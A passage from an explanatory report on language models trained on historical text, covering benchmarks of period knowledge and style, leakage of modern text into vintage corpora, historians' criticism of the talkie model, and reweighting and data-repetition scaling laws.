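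The two versions of talkie provide the best evidence that the training text matters, because they are the same size. The version trained on old text did better on all three kinds of question, including facts and reasoning. Some of the modern models did worse than random guessing on the longer answers. Underwood and colleagues explain that style strongly affects the probability a model assigns to a long passage, so a wrong answer that sounds modern can score higher than the real one.

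Fine-tuning the small Qwen model raised its score on predicting missing text from 8.6 to 36.2 percent, but its score on facts and reasoning fell slightly. The training apparently made the model better at predicting period prose without improving its knowledge of the period.

### Free writing favors commercial models

The second method lets a model answer in its own words. For 520 of the simpler questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the answer with the real one without knowing which is which, and the answer passes if it is at least as good. In checks with known answers, this judge was wrong less than 5 percent of the time. The other 346 questions, which include all the writing tasks, get partial credit. Claude Sonnet 5 compares the answer with each of the real answers and distractors in turn, and the researchers convert the results into a measure of strength, θ, with the Bradley–Terry model:

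probability that answer A beats answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_B − θ_A))

Chess ratings work in a similar way. Two equally strong answers each have a 50 percent chance of winning, and an answer that is one unit stronger has a 73 percent chance. The researchers then set the scale so that the average real answer scores 90 out of 100. They tested no Claude models because they used Claude as the judge.

A separate score, date fidelity, measures how closely the style of a model's answers fits the requested dates. A score of 100 means that a trained judge can't distinguish the answers by date from real passages of the same age and length.

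| Model | Missing text | Writing | Facts and reasoning | Date fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie 1930, tuned to follow instructions | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 |

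Commercial models trained mainly on modern text did best by a wide margin. Talkie beat GPT-4o on the writing questions but scored far below newer models. These results don't show that old text is poor training data, because Talkie is small, and Underwood and colleagues think its tuning left it unable to follow complicated instructions. It scored only 6.3 on missing text when it had to write the answer, although the untuned version had picked the right answer 39.5 percent of the time. A vintage model as large and as well tuned as GPT-6 Astra might do much better, but nobody has built one.

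Part of the earlier finding about prompting is also out of date. GPT-4o imitated period style poorly in both studies, but GPT-6 Astra scored 99.3 for date fidelity without fine-tuning. Its average error was four years, compared with 79 for GPT-4o. Prompting can now produce text that a judge dates correctly, at least for the century of English tested.

A model can get the date right without sounding real. A second trained judge, which distinguishes human writing from imitations by models, gave GPT-6 Astra only 23.7 out of 100 for authenticity. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 scored 88.4, but it did worse than the original model on missing text and on facts. Underwood and colleagues advise against giving the authenticity score much weight because fine-tuning can easily raise it.

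Word choice can also carry modern assumptions. A medical textbook from 1888 states, "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke." A modern model called the heart's contraction and relaxation the "primary driver" of blood flow. Every word in the model's answer existed in 1888, but the phrase "primary driver" was rare before 1960. It also implies that there may be other causes, while "the real cause" implies only one, and that difference might matter to a historian of medicine.

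The best models now tend to exaggerate the past more than they modernize it. Underwood and colleagues found that characters in imitation Victorian dialogue said "thee" and "thou" where characters in real Victorian dialogue wouldn't have, and that women became unusually pious. Reasoning models can often recognize such faults. When the researchers showed them their own poor answers next to real ones, the models picked the real answer 71 to 84 percent of the time. A multiple-choice version of the test would have made the models look much better at representing the past than they are.

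Scores on the writing questions have risen quickly, by 18 points from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and by another 28 from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6. The researchers estimate that each 10-point difference adds about 5 percentage points to the chance that a human reader prefers the higher-scoring model's answer. By that estimate, a reader would prefer GPT-5.6's answer to GPT-4o's about 73 percent of the time. The estimate comes from only six readers, who agreed with one another on two-thirds of the pairs they judged.

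The best scoring method depends on the use. A student who wants to talk to an imaginary Victorian needs one plausible answer at a time, so free writing is the better test. A historian might want to know how acceptable a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book would have been in 1850. That requires accurate probabilities, which a fluent chatbot may not have, so likelihood scoring is more useful.

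### What nobody tests

Nobody has a test of how well models know people who left few records, because test writers need records to check the answers. Chronologic comes closer than most, since Underwood and colleagues deliberately looked for neglected voices, but all its answers still come from texts that a library kept. They acknowledge that a model meant to represent people picked at random from the streets of 1850 would need a different benchmark, which would be very difficult to build.

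The tests also don't measure whether a model can estimate how common an opinion was. A model could do well on Chronologic by writing a convincing paragraph for a bishop and another for a mill owner, without being able to estimate how many people agreed with either. Someone who asks what "Victorians thought" about strikes needs that information too. Surviving texts can't fully supply it, since a model could match the balance of opinion in print exactly and still be wrong about people who never published.

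Another neglected skill is recognizing when nobody knows the answer. Chronologic has 62 questions that a model should decline because people at the time lacked the information, not because the evidence has since disappeared. The Seshat databank records where scholars don't know the answer, but HiST-LLM left those entries out. Including them, with "unknown" as a fifth option, would show whether a model can tell a gap in the historical record from a fact it hasn't learned.

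Newly found documents could help test what models know about people who left few records. If an archive catalogued a box of strikers' letters that had not yet been put online, researchers could ask models what the strikers had wanted and check the answers against the letters. No model could have memorized the answers, so the test would measure how well models infer missing information from related sources. It would still cover only strikers whose letters had survived.

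## Models trained only on old text

A developer who trains a vintage model removes modern text from the corpus and leaves the older text unchanged. Suppose again that people in the 1850s did half their writing by hand, but that handwriting makes up only 3 percent of a corpus's text from that decade. If the developer deleted every document from other decades, handwriting would still make up 3 percent of what remained. Vintage models can therefore help researchers separate the effect of modern text outnumbering old text from the effect of which old documents survived and were digitized.

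### Small models from a limited supply

The best-known vintage model is talkie, which Levine and colleagues released in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose that cutoff because American copyright on later works had not yet expired.

*A Language Model from 1913* describes TypewriterLM, which came out in June 2026. A team of economic historians built Ranke-4B, a family of models with different cutoff dates. *Wieszcz-XIX* describes three small Polish models, and *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a model trained on classical Chinese.

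| Model | Training text | Parameters | Tokens in corpus | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | English, before 1931 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 20 |
| TypewriterLM | English, 1700 to 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 7.5 |
| Ranke-4B | English, cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion | 20 |
| Wieszcz-XIX, largest version | Polish, 1800 to 1918 | 349 million | 6.7 billion | 19 |
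| Lüshi-1840 | Classical Chinese, before 1840 | 983 million | 1.24 billion | 1.3 |

A common rule of thumb is that a developer gets the most from a given amount of computation by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. The amount of digitized old text therefore limits the size of a vintage model. Developers can repeat the text, as TypewriterLM's developers did about 2.6 times and Liu did almost five times, but repetition helps less. In the Polish experiments, using the next larger model size improved predictions about twice as much as a second pass over the corpus. Larger models learn rarer facts, so a shortage of old text limits what a vintage model can learn even about its own period.

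Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough by the same rule for a model of about 50 billion parameters. They had hoped to release a model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) in the summer of 2026. In mid-September their website still described that model as a plan, and *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a paper from the same month, called the existing talkie one of the largest models of its kind. No larger version appears to have come out since.

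### talkie and its modern twin

To measure what talkie loses by training on old text, Levine and colleagues trained a second model, with the same architecture and amount of computation, on FineWeb, a corpus of modern web pages. The two models did about equally well on tests of basic language understanding and numeracy, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would have been anachronistic in 1930 roughly halved that gap.

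About half the gap therefore came from questions that required knowledge later than talkie's corpus. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor OCR and differences in subject matter explain the rest. Both are plausible, since their experiments showed that models learn much less from garbled text, and a corpus full of patents and court cases may contain little about the subjects that test writers favor. But the comparison can't show how much each one matters, because talkie's corpus differs from its twin's in date, transcription quality and type of document. Training a third model on web text with artificial OCR errors would help to isolate the effect of transcription.

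Modern wording in test questions may also put vintage models at a disadvantage. TypewriterLM's developers tested this with HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They kept scenes about fairly timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, and had Claude rewrite about 2,000 of them in older prose. "Baking cookies", for example, might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2 to 54.0 percent, while TypewriterLM's rose from 36.2 to 40.0 percent and talkie's barely changed. Claude may have made some of the questions harder in other ways, but that wouldn't explain why TypewriterLM improved.

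The vintage model talkie beat its twin on Chronologic's likelihood scores, so how much worse a vintage model appears to perform depends partly on whether people from its period or ours wrote the test.

### Recalling events

TypewriterLM's developers also tested whether vintage models could recall events. Their benchmark, History-Event, has 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines. For the recall test, they kept 1,744 events that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could describe and date correctly. They then asked the vintage models what each event was and when it happened, and used Gemini to grade the answers.

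The strict standard required an answer to give the right year and some correct information not already in the question. The relaxed standard did not require the year.

| Model | Events before the cutoff, strict | Events before the cutoff, relaxed | Events after the cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| talkie, chat version | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.4% |
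| TypewriterLM, best chat version by the strict standard | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, chat version | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The chat version of talkie recalled about 12 times as many events as the base model under the strict standard. It probably didn't learn most of those facts during the extra training, which mainly taught it to answer questions. The base models' low scores are therefore a poor guide to how much they learned from their corpora.

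The choice of events in History-Event also reflects modern interests. Wikipedia's editors include many events because of what happened later, which is what Trouillot meant by retrospective significance. Gemini then removed any event it couldn't identify. A newspaper reader in 1913 would have known about many scandals, strikes and elections that modern timelines leave out. A vintage model might know about them too, but it would gain no points for that. History-Event therefore measures how well a model can recover the modern outline of history from old text.

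### Knowledge that ends before the cutoff

A cutoff based on writing dates tends to leave a model with little information about the last years before it, because people often write about events long afterwards. Liu's Chinese model shows this clearly. The test text was a history of the Qing dynasty that scholars compiled between 1914 and 1927 and that wasn't in the training corpus. It narrates events year by year, so Liu could measure how predictable the entries for each period were. To allow for passages that any model would find difficult, Liu compared the model with a modern one, Qwen2.5-7B:

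relative surprise = (bits per character for Lüshi-1840) / (bits per character for the modern model)

Lüshi-1840's relative surprise was 0.96 for events up to 1820 and 1.33 for events after 1840, an increase of 38 percent. When Liu compared other modern models with Qwen in the same way, their figures changed by about 1 percent or less. But in practice, Lüshi-1840's coverage ends nearer 1820 than 1840. Its relative surprise was already 1.04 for the 1820s and 1.10 for the 1830s. The court chronicles that make up much of its later material stop in 1820, and officials didn't compile those for the next reign until 1856.

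A second experiment supports this explanation. Liu trained two smaller models, one on the same corpus and one on that corpus plus 2.7 percent more text, mostly later court records. Their results were within 2 percent of each other for every decade up to the 1810s. For the 1820s, when the added records begin, the model trained without them needed 7 percent more bits per character, and from the 1840s it needed 10 to 20 percent more.

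The lag is longer for people than for events. Liu tested whether the model could match historical figures with their courtesy names, which educated Chinese people took as adults. Given four options, it was right for 82 percent of people who had died before 1800 but only 43 percent of a small group born between 1760 and 1800. Many people in the second group would have been well known before 1840, but biographers usually wrote about people after their deaths. Qwen2.5-7B, which is seven times as large, scored 73 percent on the people who had died before 1800. Training only on old text can therefore give a small model better knowledge of well-documented people from the distant past than a larger model has.

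English vintage models have a different imbalance. TypewriterLM's corpus begins in 1700, but most of the text is from 1800 to 1900. Underwood and colleagues suspect that talkie's corpus contains more text from the years close to 1930, because publishers issued more books over time. This might explain why talkie tends to sound too modern when imitating the nineteenth century. A model with a 1930 cutoff still learns from books that people in 1930 would have considered badly out of date, and ordinary pretraining gives no priority to the medicine of the 1920s over that of the 1830s.

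### One library's Polish

The documentation for Wieszcz-XIX includes unusually detailed records of where the text came from. The corpus has about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918, when there was no independent Polish state and three empires ruled most Poles. A single institution, the Jagiellonian Digital Library in Kraków, supplied 78.6 percent of the text. The table uses the borders of 1914 and covers the documents downloaded from the Internet Archive, which contain more than 99 percent of the corpus.

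| Type or place of publication | Share of documents | Share of text |
|---|---|---|
| Periodical issues | 94.2% | 81.2% |
| Books and pamphlets | 2.0% | 10.3% |
| Austria-Hungary | 62.0% | 58.6% |
| Russian Empire | 22.8% | 18.9% |
| German Empire | 6.1% | 4.1% |
| No place recorded | 7.2% | 16.0% |

More Polish speakers lived in the Russian Empire than in Austria-Hungary, but the corpus has about three times as much text from Austria-Hungary. Part of the difference may reflect how much was published, because Austria gave its Polish province considerable autonomy and Russia restricted Polish publishing. A library in Kraków would also have collected more from its own region. The records can't show how much each contributed.

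The corpus also has a gap for a purely technical reason. Poland's National Library holds what the developer considers the best press of the period, but its server refused requests for the text when the developer was collecting documents in summer 2026. By November, the text was free to download without an account.

The usage of a few periodicals can easily be mistaken for that of a whole region. Polish printers at the time spelled the word for "commission" either *komisya* or *komisja*. The newer *-cja* type of spelling accounts for 52 percent of such words in text from the Russian Empire, 24 percent in text from Austria-Hungary and 7 percent in text from the German Empire. These differences came largely from each periodical's house style. In Lwów (now Lviv), *Gazeta Lwowska* used the newer spelling 5 percent of the time and *Dziennik Polski* 98 percent.

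The developer plotted the spelling by decade for Warsaw, Kraków and Lwów. For the median point on the chart, the largest periodical supplied 47 percent of the words, so a change in the mix of periodicals could look like a change in spelling. In an invented example, *Gazeta Lwowska* supplies 80 percent of the relevant words from Lwów in one decade and *Dziennik Polski* the other 20 percent, and the shares are reversed in the next. The newer spelling would rise from about 24 to 79 percent even if neither paper changed its style.

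The models learned this mixture of house styles, and the largest one reproduced it in roughly the proportions that the libraries happened to supply. When the developer gave that model neutral openings to continue, it used the newer spelling 27 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent in similar passages held back from training, a difference well within the margin of error. A model could learn a blend of the newspapers' opinions in the same way, including those of *Gazeta Lwowska*, the provincial government's official newspaper. But opinions are much harder to count than spellings, and the developer didn't try to measure them.

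### How later text gets in

When someone asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed three New Deal laws. It dated two of them to 1935, although Congress passed all three in 1933. It can also give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had used a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic wording from the training data, but some later text evidently remained.

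Wrong dates are one cause of leakage. TypewriterLM's developers relied on catalogue dates, which gave only the first year of the series for some journals, so a journal founded before 1913 could bring in volumes from decades later. They traced the model's answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 to misdated volumes.

Liu's sources had no publication dates, so for a first version of the corpus, Liu dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The corpus turned out to contain very little from after 1644, though it included scattered material from the twentieth century. When Liu gave the resulting model a list of emperors' reign names ending with the one in use in 1840, it continued with the next, which began in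 1851.

For the second version, Liu used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to judge when 9,643 books were written, from clues such as their titles and opening characters. It couldn't date 825 of them, so Liu left those out, and acknowledges that this biases the corpus against poorly documented genres. Ranke-4B's developers made a similar choice. In a Hacker News discussion of how modern text might get into the model, DGoettlich, one of the developers, explained that the team dropped documents when the source's date was uncertain, and used the latest date when there were several (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025). These rules help keep modern text out, but they can also remove old documents that were badly catalogued.

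A copy of an old work can contain newer text. Modern editors add introductions and footnotes to old books, and libraries add stamps and catalogue numbers. One Chinese medical classic in Liu's final corpus still has 2,741 notes by an editor from 1924. The Polish corpus includes 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s, because the library that supplied them classified translations by the period of the original work.

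Searching for modern words catches many of these problems but also flags some text that is actually old. The Polish developer found "Stalin" as a surname in a newspaper from 1914, the year 1289 misread as 1989, and a comic piece from 1905 set in 1953. A filter that deleted every such document would remove some of what people at the time wrote about the future. After adjusting for cases like these, the developer removed about 2.5 percent of the text, including duplicates, and the number of documents containing "Hitler" fell from 331 to zero.

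Liu points out that finding none of a filter's listed words in a corpus shows only that the filter ran. Liu searched the Chinese corpus for signs of later text that the filter hadn't checked for, and found prefaces from the 1840s, at least four books probably written after 1840, and notes by Japanese editors from as late as 1928. None of Liu's tests of the finished model had revealed this material.

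The Polish developer got a more reassuring result by testing the models on 14 later words that weren't on the filter's list, such as those for penicillin, radar and supermarket. The largest model predicted these words much less well than words from the period, at about 4 bits per byte compared with 0.9. Modern vocabulary therefore seems very rare in the corpus, though it could still contain later ideas expressed in older words.

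History-Event found little leakage in any vintage model, but a model that recalls few events from its own period would probably recall few leaked ones too. A small percentage of a corpus can also be a lot of text. The Polish developer knows that later text makes up at least 0.04 percent of the corpus. The same proportion of talkie's corpus would be 104 million tokens, or more than 400 average volumes from Harvard's collection.

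### Modern judges

Training a model to hold a conversation can also expose it to modern influence. Levine and colleagues began with questions and answers based on old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged talkie's responses to new prompts, and the researchers trained talkie to favor the kind Claude judged better. Claude's average rating for how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A final round of training used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

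A judge can change how a model answers without supplying any facts. After this process, an earlier, smaller version of talkie answered in numbered lists, like a web article. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that modern feedback inevitably affects the model, and they hope eventually to use vintage models as judges. Until then, a modern AI's preferences help determine which of the many voices in the old text the model uses.

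TypewriterLM's developers tried to keep modern language out of the answers. Each training answer had to come from a document written before 1913 and could contain only words from that document, apart from common function words such as "the" and "this". This produced 287,860 examples for the larger of two training sets. The method still involved modern models, since Claude wrote the instructions for the smaller set and an AI judge helped select examples. It is hard to tell how the stricter method affected performance. TypewriterLM did worse than talkie on History-Event, but it also has fewer parameters and trained on about a fifth as much distinct text.

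### The historians' objection

In July 2026, the Canadian website Active History published *The Archive is Not a Toy*, a criticism of talkie by the doctoral students Polay, Farr and Jack, two of whom are historians. They argue that talkie's corpus is probably dominated by white, male and elite writers, and apparently has no handwritten sources. They write that the model therefore speaks for the past "in the voice of its narrowest slice".

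They object partly to the choice of sources. Levine and colleagues used material that was easy to obtain and free of copyright. Farr met two of them five months before the release and recalls asking what the corpus would leave out and how they would acknowledge the gaps. By Farr's account, they showed only vague interest and considered the questions beyond the project's scope.

Polay and colleagues also object to presenting the model as a chatbot "from 1930". When they asked whether it would let a Black professor teach its child, it generated a refusal that defended segregation. A casual user might mistake this answer for what people in 1930 thought, but it is one opinion generated from a selection of printed sources. Historians have spent decades recovering other perspectives, for example by using colonial ledgers to trace the lives of enslaved people.

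The talkie team acknowledges some of these limits. Levine and colleagues warn that the model reflects the culture and values of its texts and can be offensive. They say they used only English texts because checking the data requires close familiarity with the documents, and they are native English speakers. They call adding other languages a high priority, partly to include a wider range of perspectives. But their announcement doesn't say how much of the corpus came from each kind of source, region or decade. When talkie came out, Willison (2026), a software developer, hoped the team would release the training data, since its copyright had expired. As of July they had not, so nobody outside the team can check how unrepresentative the corpus is.

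TypewriterLM's developers are more explicit, describing their model as reflecting "one possible 1913 worldview". Supporters of vintage models are not always this clear. Broadstreet's *History LLMs*, a blog post about their use in social science, states that a true history model reflects "the mental worlds embedded in historical texts". This is defensible as a claim about the texts, but readers could easily take it as a claim about everyone who lived at the time.

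Such models can also sound confident about things they have no information on. When the Polish developer asked the largest model when the Berlin Wall fell, it answered 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, apparently treating it as a union of royal houses. These mistakes are obvious today, but a user would find it much harder to spot an invented account of what farm laborers thought in 1896.

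Polay and colleagues' criticism is strongest on representation and disclosure, but some of their proposed remedies wouldn't address those problems. They complain that the team took only minimal steps to protect users from bigoted answers. A stricter safety filter would protect users, but it could also hide prejudices that were common in 1930, and it wouldn't add any missing perspectives. They say that complete answers require "complete foundations", yet they also point out that many of the necessary sources don't exist in machine-readable form. They also suggest warning users that the output is incomplete and reflects a narrow perspective. This would be easier to adopt, and the warning would be more accurate than the current label, "potentially inappropriate".

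The Polish developer takes a middle position, keeping the prejudice in the research models but advising against a public chatbot without filters and a clear explanation. To estimate how common the prejudice is, the developer examined 2,577 continuations of neutral openings and found that 12.4 percent mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. The developer read 32 of those that did and judged three to be prejudiced, which suggests a rate of about 1 percent of all continuations, though the sample is too small for a reliable estimate. When five modern AI models judged a similar set, the one that found the most prejudice found more than six times as much as the one that found the least.

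## Reweighting and its limits

A developer can keep modern text, which the makers of vintage models remove, and give old documents more weight in training. Survey statisticians have long used weights to correct samples that contain too much of one group and too little of another.

### Weights for the 1830s novels

To save time, Riddell and Bassett searched for only a random 32 of the 90 novels from 1836, along with every novel from 1838. Each novel from 1836 therefore had a 32 in 90 chance of being sampled. To estimate a total for both years, a statistician would count each of the 32 as 90/32, or about 2.8, novels.

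This is inverse-probability weighting. An item that had probability p of entering the sample gets a weight of 1/p:

estimated total = sum, over the items in the sample, of (value of the item) / p

The value might be 1, to count novels, or the number of pages in each, to count pages. An item with value y adds y/p to the estimate if it is in the sample and nothing if it isn't. It therefore adds an average of p × (y/p) = y over all possible samples, which is its contribution to the true total.

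A researcher has to estimate each novel's probability of being scanned, because libraries didn't choose novels at random. The usual method is to divide the novels into strata and use the share of each stratum that libraries scanned. If they scanned n of the N novels in a stratum, each scanned novel gets a weight of N/n. The weight is 28/19 = 1.47 for single-volume novels by women and 44/42 = 1.05 for multivolume novels by men.

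| Author and format | Weight | Share of scanned novels | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, single volume | 1.47 | 17.9% | 22.2% |
| Woman, multivolume | 1.10 | 18.9% | 17.5% |
| Man, single volume | 1.18 | 16.0% | 15.9% |
| Man, multivolume | 1.05 | 39.6% | 34.9% |
| Gender unknown, single volume | 1.80 | 4.7% | 7.1% |
| Gender unknown, multivolume | 1.00 | 2.8% | 2.4% |

After weighting, the mix of gender and format matches that of the 126 published novels. But nine of the women's single-volume novels have no scan, and weighting works only if they resembled the 19 that do. Riddell and Bassett give reasons to doubt this. Libraries may have shelved juvenile fiction separately, and scanning teams may have skipped those shelves. Novels with large print runs were also more likely to end up in libraries, but most print runs are unknown, so researchers can't weight by them.

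Suppose that ten of the 28 novels were religious tales and that libraries scanned three of the ten. Religious tales would make up 36 percent of the group but 16 percent of its scans. Weighting would leave the figure at 16 percent, because all 19 scanned novels have the same weight.

### What the weights require

Inverse-probability weighting works if someone knows the original totals, every stratum has some surviving text, and selection within each stratum does not depend on content. British novels of the 1830s probably come closer to meeting these conditions than most of the historical record.

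Even for novels, the totals depend on how a novel is defined. Riddell and Bassett counted prose fiction of at least 90 pages that wasn't mainly for children under 13. The standard bibliography of novels from 1770 to 1836 puts religious and juvenile fiction in appendices, so a researcher who used only its main list would get different weights. For newspapers, the Victorian press directories give the number of titles but not the number of words. For medieval romances, the Chao1 formula gives only a minimum total, so weights based on it will tend to be too low. No list exists of the letters that mill workers wrote. If they wrote twice as many as a developer assumes, the correct weight is twice as large.

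Reweighting cannot recover a stratum with no text. The British Library had scanned none of the multivolume novels from 1836 that Riddell and Bassett checked, so in a corpus made only from its scans, calculating a weight for those novels would require dividing by zero. Merging strata avoids the error but only hides the problem. For example, nobody has digitized the colonial papers from Mozambique in Lisbon's overseas archive. If a developer put Mozambique and Angola in one stratum, the Angolan papers would get a higher weight, and the corpus would still contain nothing from the Mozambican ones.

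The last condition fails when people destroy records because of what is in them. Suppose British officials burned the most embarrassing half of a colony's files. Each surviving file would get a weight of 2, and the model would train twice as much on a selection that makes British rule look better than it was.

Dividing documents into finer strata makes it more plausible that the missing ones resemble the survivors, but it leaves fewer survivors in each stratum. If Riddell and Bassett had split their six groups by four genres, they would have had 24 strata for 106 scanned novels, and some strata would probably have been empty.

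### Effective sample size

Weighting also makes results depend more heavily on a few documents. Statisticians express this cost as an effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The formula for effective sample size comes from comparing the variances of two averages. If every document has the same variance, σ², an ordinary average of n documents has variance σ²/n. A weighted average has variance σ² × (sum of squared weights) / (sum of weights)². The effective sample size is the n that makes these two variances equal.

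The 106 weighted novels carry as much information as about 103 unweighted ones, because their weights are all similar. Reweighting loses much more information when one group is rare. Suppose a corpus has 10 old documents and 90 modern ones, and a developer wants each group to count for half. The developer could give each old document a weight of 5 and each modern one a weight of 5/9, so that each group's weights add up to 50. The square of the total weight is 100², and the squared weights add up to about 278. Dividing the first by the second gives 36, so the 100 weighted documents carry as much information as 36 unweighted ones.

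Adding modern documents would hardly help. When two groups each count for half, the effective sample size can't exceed four times the size of the smaller group, so ten old documents and a million modern ones would have an effective size below 40. In the earlier invented corpus, with 3.5 units of text from the 1850s and 1,800 from the 2010s, giving the two decades equal weight would reduce the effective size to about 14 units.

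These figures apply to estimating an average, such as the share of documents that support a strike. A language model learns many things at once, and modern text teaches it grammar and vocabulary that also help with old text. The formula therefore can't predict how well a model trained on a reweighted corpus will perform, but training repeatedly on the same few documents has its own drawback.

### Filling a training run with old text

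Developers usually apply weights by sampling some documents more often than others. The number of times a model trains on each old document is

passes = (old text's share of the training run × tokens in the run) / tokens of old text

If a developer has 100 billion tokens of old text and wants them to make up 10 percent of a 10-trillion-token training run, the model has to train on them ten times.

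Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured the value of repeated text by training more than 400 models with up to about 9 billion parameters. Up to four passes cost almost nothing. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that trained four times on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one that trained once on 178 billion. After that, the value of each pass fell steadily. Their formula estimates how many new tokens would be as useful:

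equivalent new tokens = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

Here U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. The table applies the formula to 100 billion old tokens in a 10-trillion-token run.

| Old text's share of the run | Passes | Old tokens trained on | Equivalent new tokens | Value per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | 100% |
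| 4% | 4 | 400 billion | 372 billion | 93% |
| 10% | 10 | 1 trillion | 777 billion | 78% |
| 20% | 20 | 2 trillion | 1.18 trillion | 59% |
| 50% | 50 | 5 trillion | 1.54 trillion | 31% |

By this estimate, a developer could give old text as a whole a much larger share of training without repeating it too many times. The 886 billion historical tokens in Common Corpus could fill 10 percent of even a 36-trillion-token run in about four passes. Small strata, which most need extra weight, tend to benefit least from each repetition because they must be repeated far more often. Suppose a developer had 1 billion tokens from nineteenth-century Indian newspapers and wanted them to fill 1 percent of a 10-trillion-token run. The model would need 100 passes over them, and the resulting 100 billion tokens would be worth only about 16 billion new ones.

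### What newer studies have revised

The 2023 formula assumes that repetition never does harm. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that it can raise a model's loss, especially in large models. They keep the benefit of extra training but add a penalty:

penalty = P × R × N / U

N is the number of parameters and P is a constant, so for the same repetition, the penalty is ten times as large for a model with ten times as many parameters. In a more detailed version of the formula, each extra pass also does more harm than the last. In one comparison, with 500 million different tokens and a fixed amount of computation, the best choice under the 2023 formula was a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven passes, which reached a perplexity of 19.3. The new formula favored 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, which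 lowered the perplexity to 17.7.

Lovelace and colleagues also found that strong weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters toward zero during training, cut the penalty from repetition by about 70 percent. The penalty therefore depends on how developers train the model as well as on the text.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how much new text would have given the same loss as the repeated text. A second pass was nearly as good as new text. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones after

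passes ≈ 2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

This is four or five passes for runs of up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten for runs of 300. The vintage model Lüshi-1840 made almost five passes over its corpus, training on about six tokens per parameter. The formula gives 4.2 passes for that ratio, so the model's repeated tokens may have been worth a little less than half as much as new ones. This estimate is rough because Chai and Xiong fitted the formula to English web text.

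Those experiments repeated a whole corpus, but a developer who adds old text to a modern corpus repeats only part of it. Chai and Xiong found that repeating part of a corpus did about a quarter of the harm their whole-corpus formula predicted. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* is closer to the case of old text. It reports more than 2,000 training runs that mixed a scarce source with abundant text. Its main example combines a limited amount of German with English web pages. The best number of passes over the German text rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. The steady supply of new English text seems to have delayed overfitting.

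Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) got much lower numbers in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*. When they mixed web text with mathematics, code, Wikipedia or medical text, three to six passes worked best, depending on the subject. The difference may have to do with how scarce the source was. The 50 million German tokens were only about 0.1 percent of the training run for a 539-million-parameter model, so 20 passes filled about 2 percent of it. Li and colleagues used sources that made up 2.5 to 10 percent of the run before any repetition, so repeating them displaced far more web text. But the best number of passes hardly changed within that range, so scarcity may not be the whole explanation. In the example of 100 billion old tokens, the old text starts at 1 percent of the run, which is between the two cases, so ten passes might be fewer than ideal or about twice the ideal number.

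The effect of repetition also depends on the type of text. When Li and colleagues kept a subject's share of the training run constant and replaced new text with repeats, results for mathematics suffered little from four passes, but results for Wikipedia became clearly worse after more than two. Old newspapers and books may be more like Wikipedia, since they contain many separate facts.

The studies disagree about how much repetition is useful for text that is hard to predict. In Li and colleagues' mixtures, the subjects with higher loss tolerated fewer passes. Chai and Xiong trained models on one source at a time and found that the most predictable sources tolerated the fewest. Repetition hurt code the most, while the loss on books hadn't begun to rise after 16 passes. Old text is hard for modern models to predict, so the first result suggests repeating it less and the second suggests repeating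 it more. Neither study tested badly transcribed newspapers.

Repeating old text probably wouldn't do much harm to a model's other abilities. When Li and colleagues repeated mathematical text, models' ability to predict news and scientific preprints changed little. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), repeating code made models worse at predicting web pages only when the code filled at least half of the training run. The paper also found that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, overfit more to repeated text.

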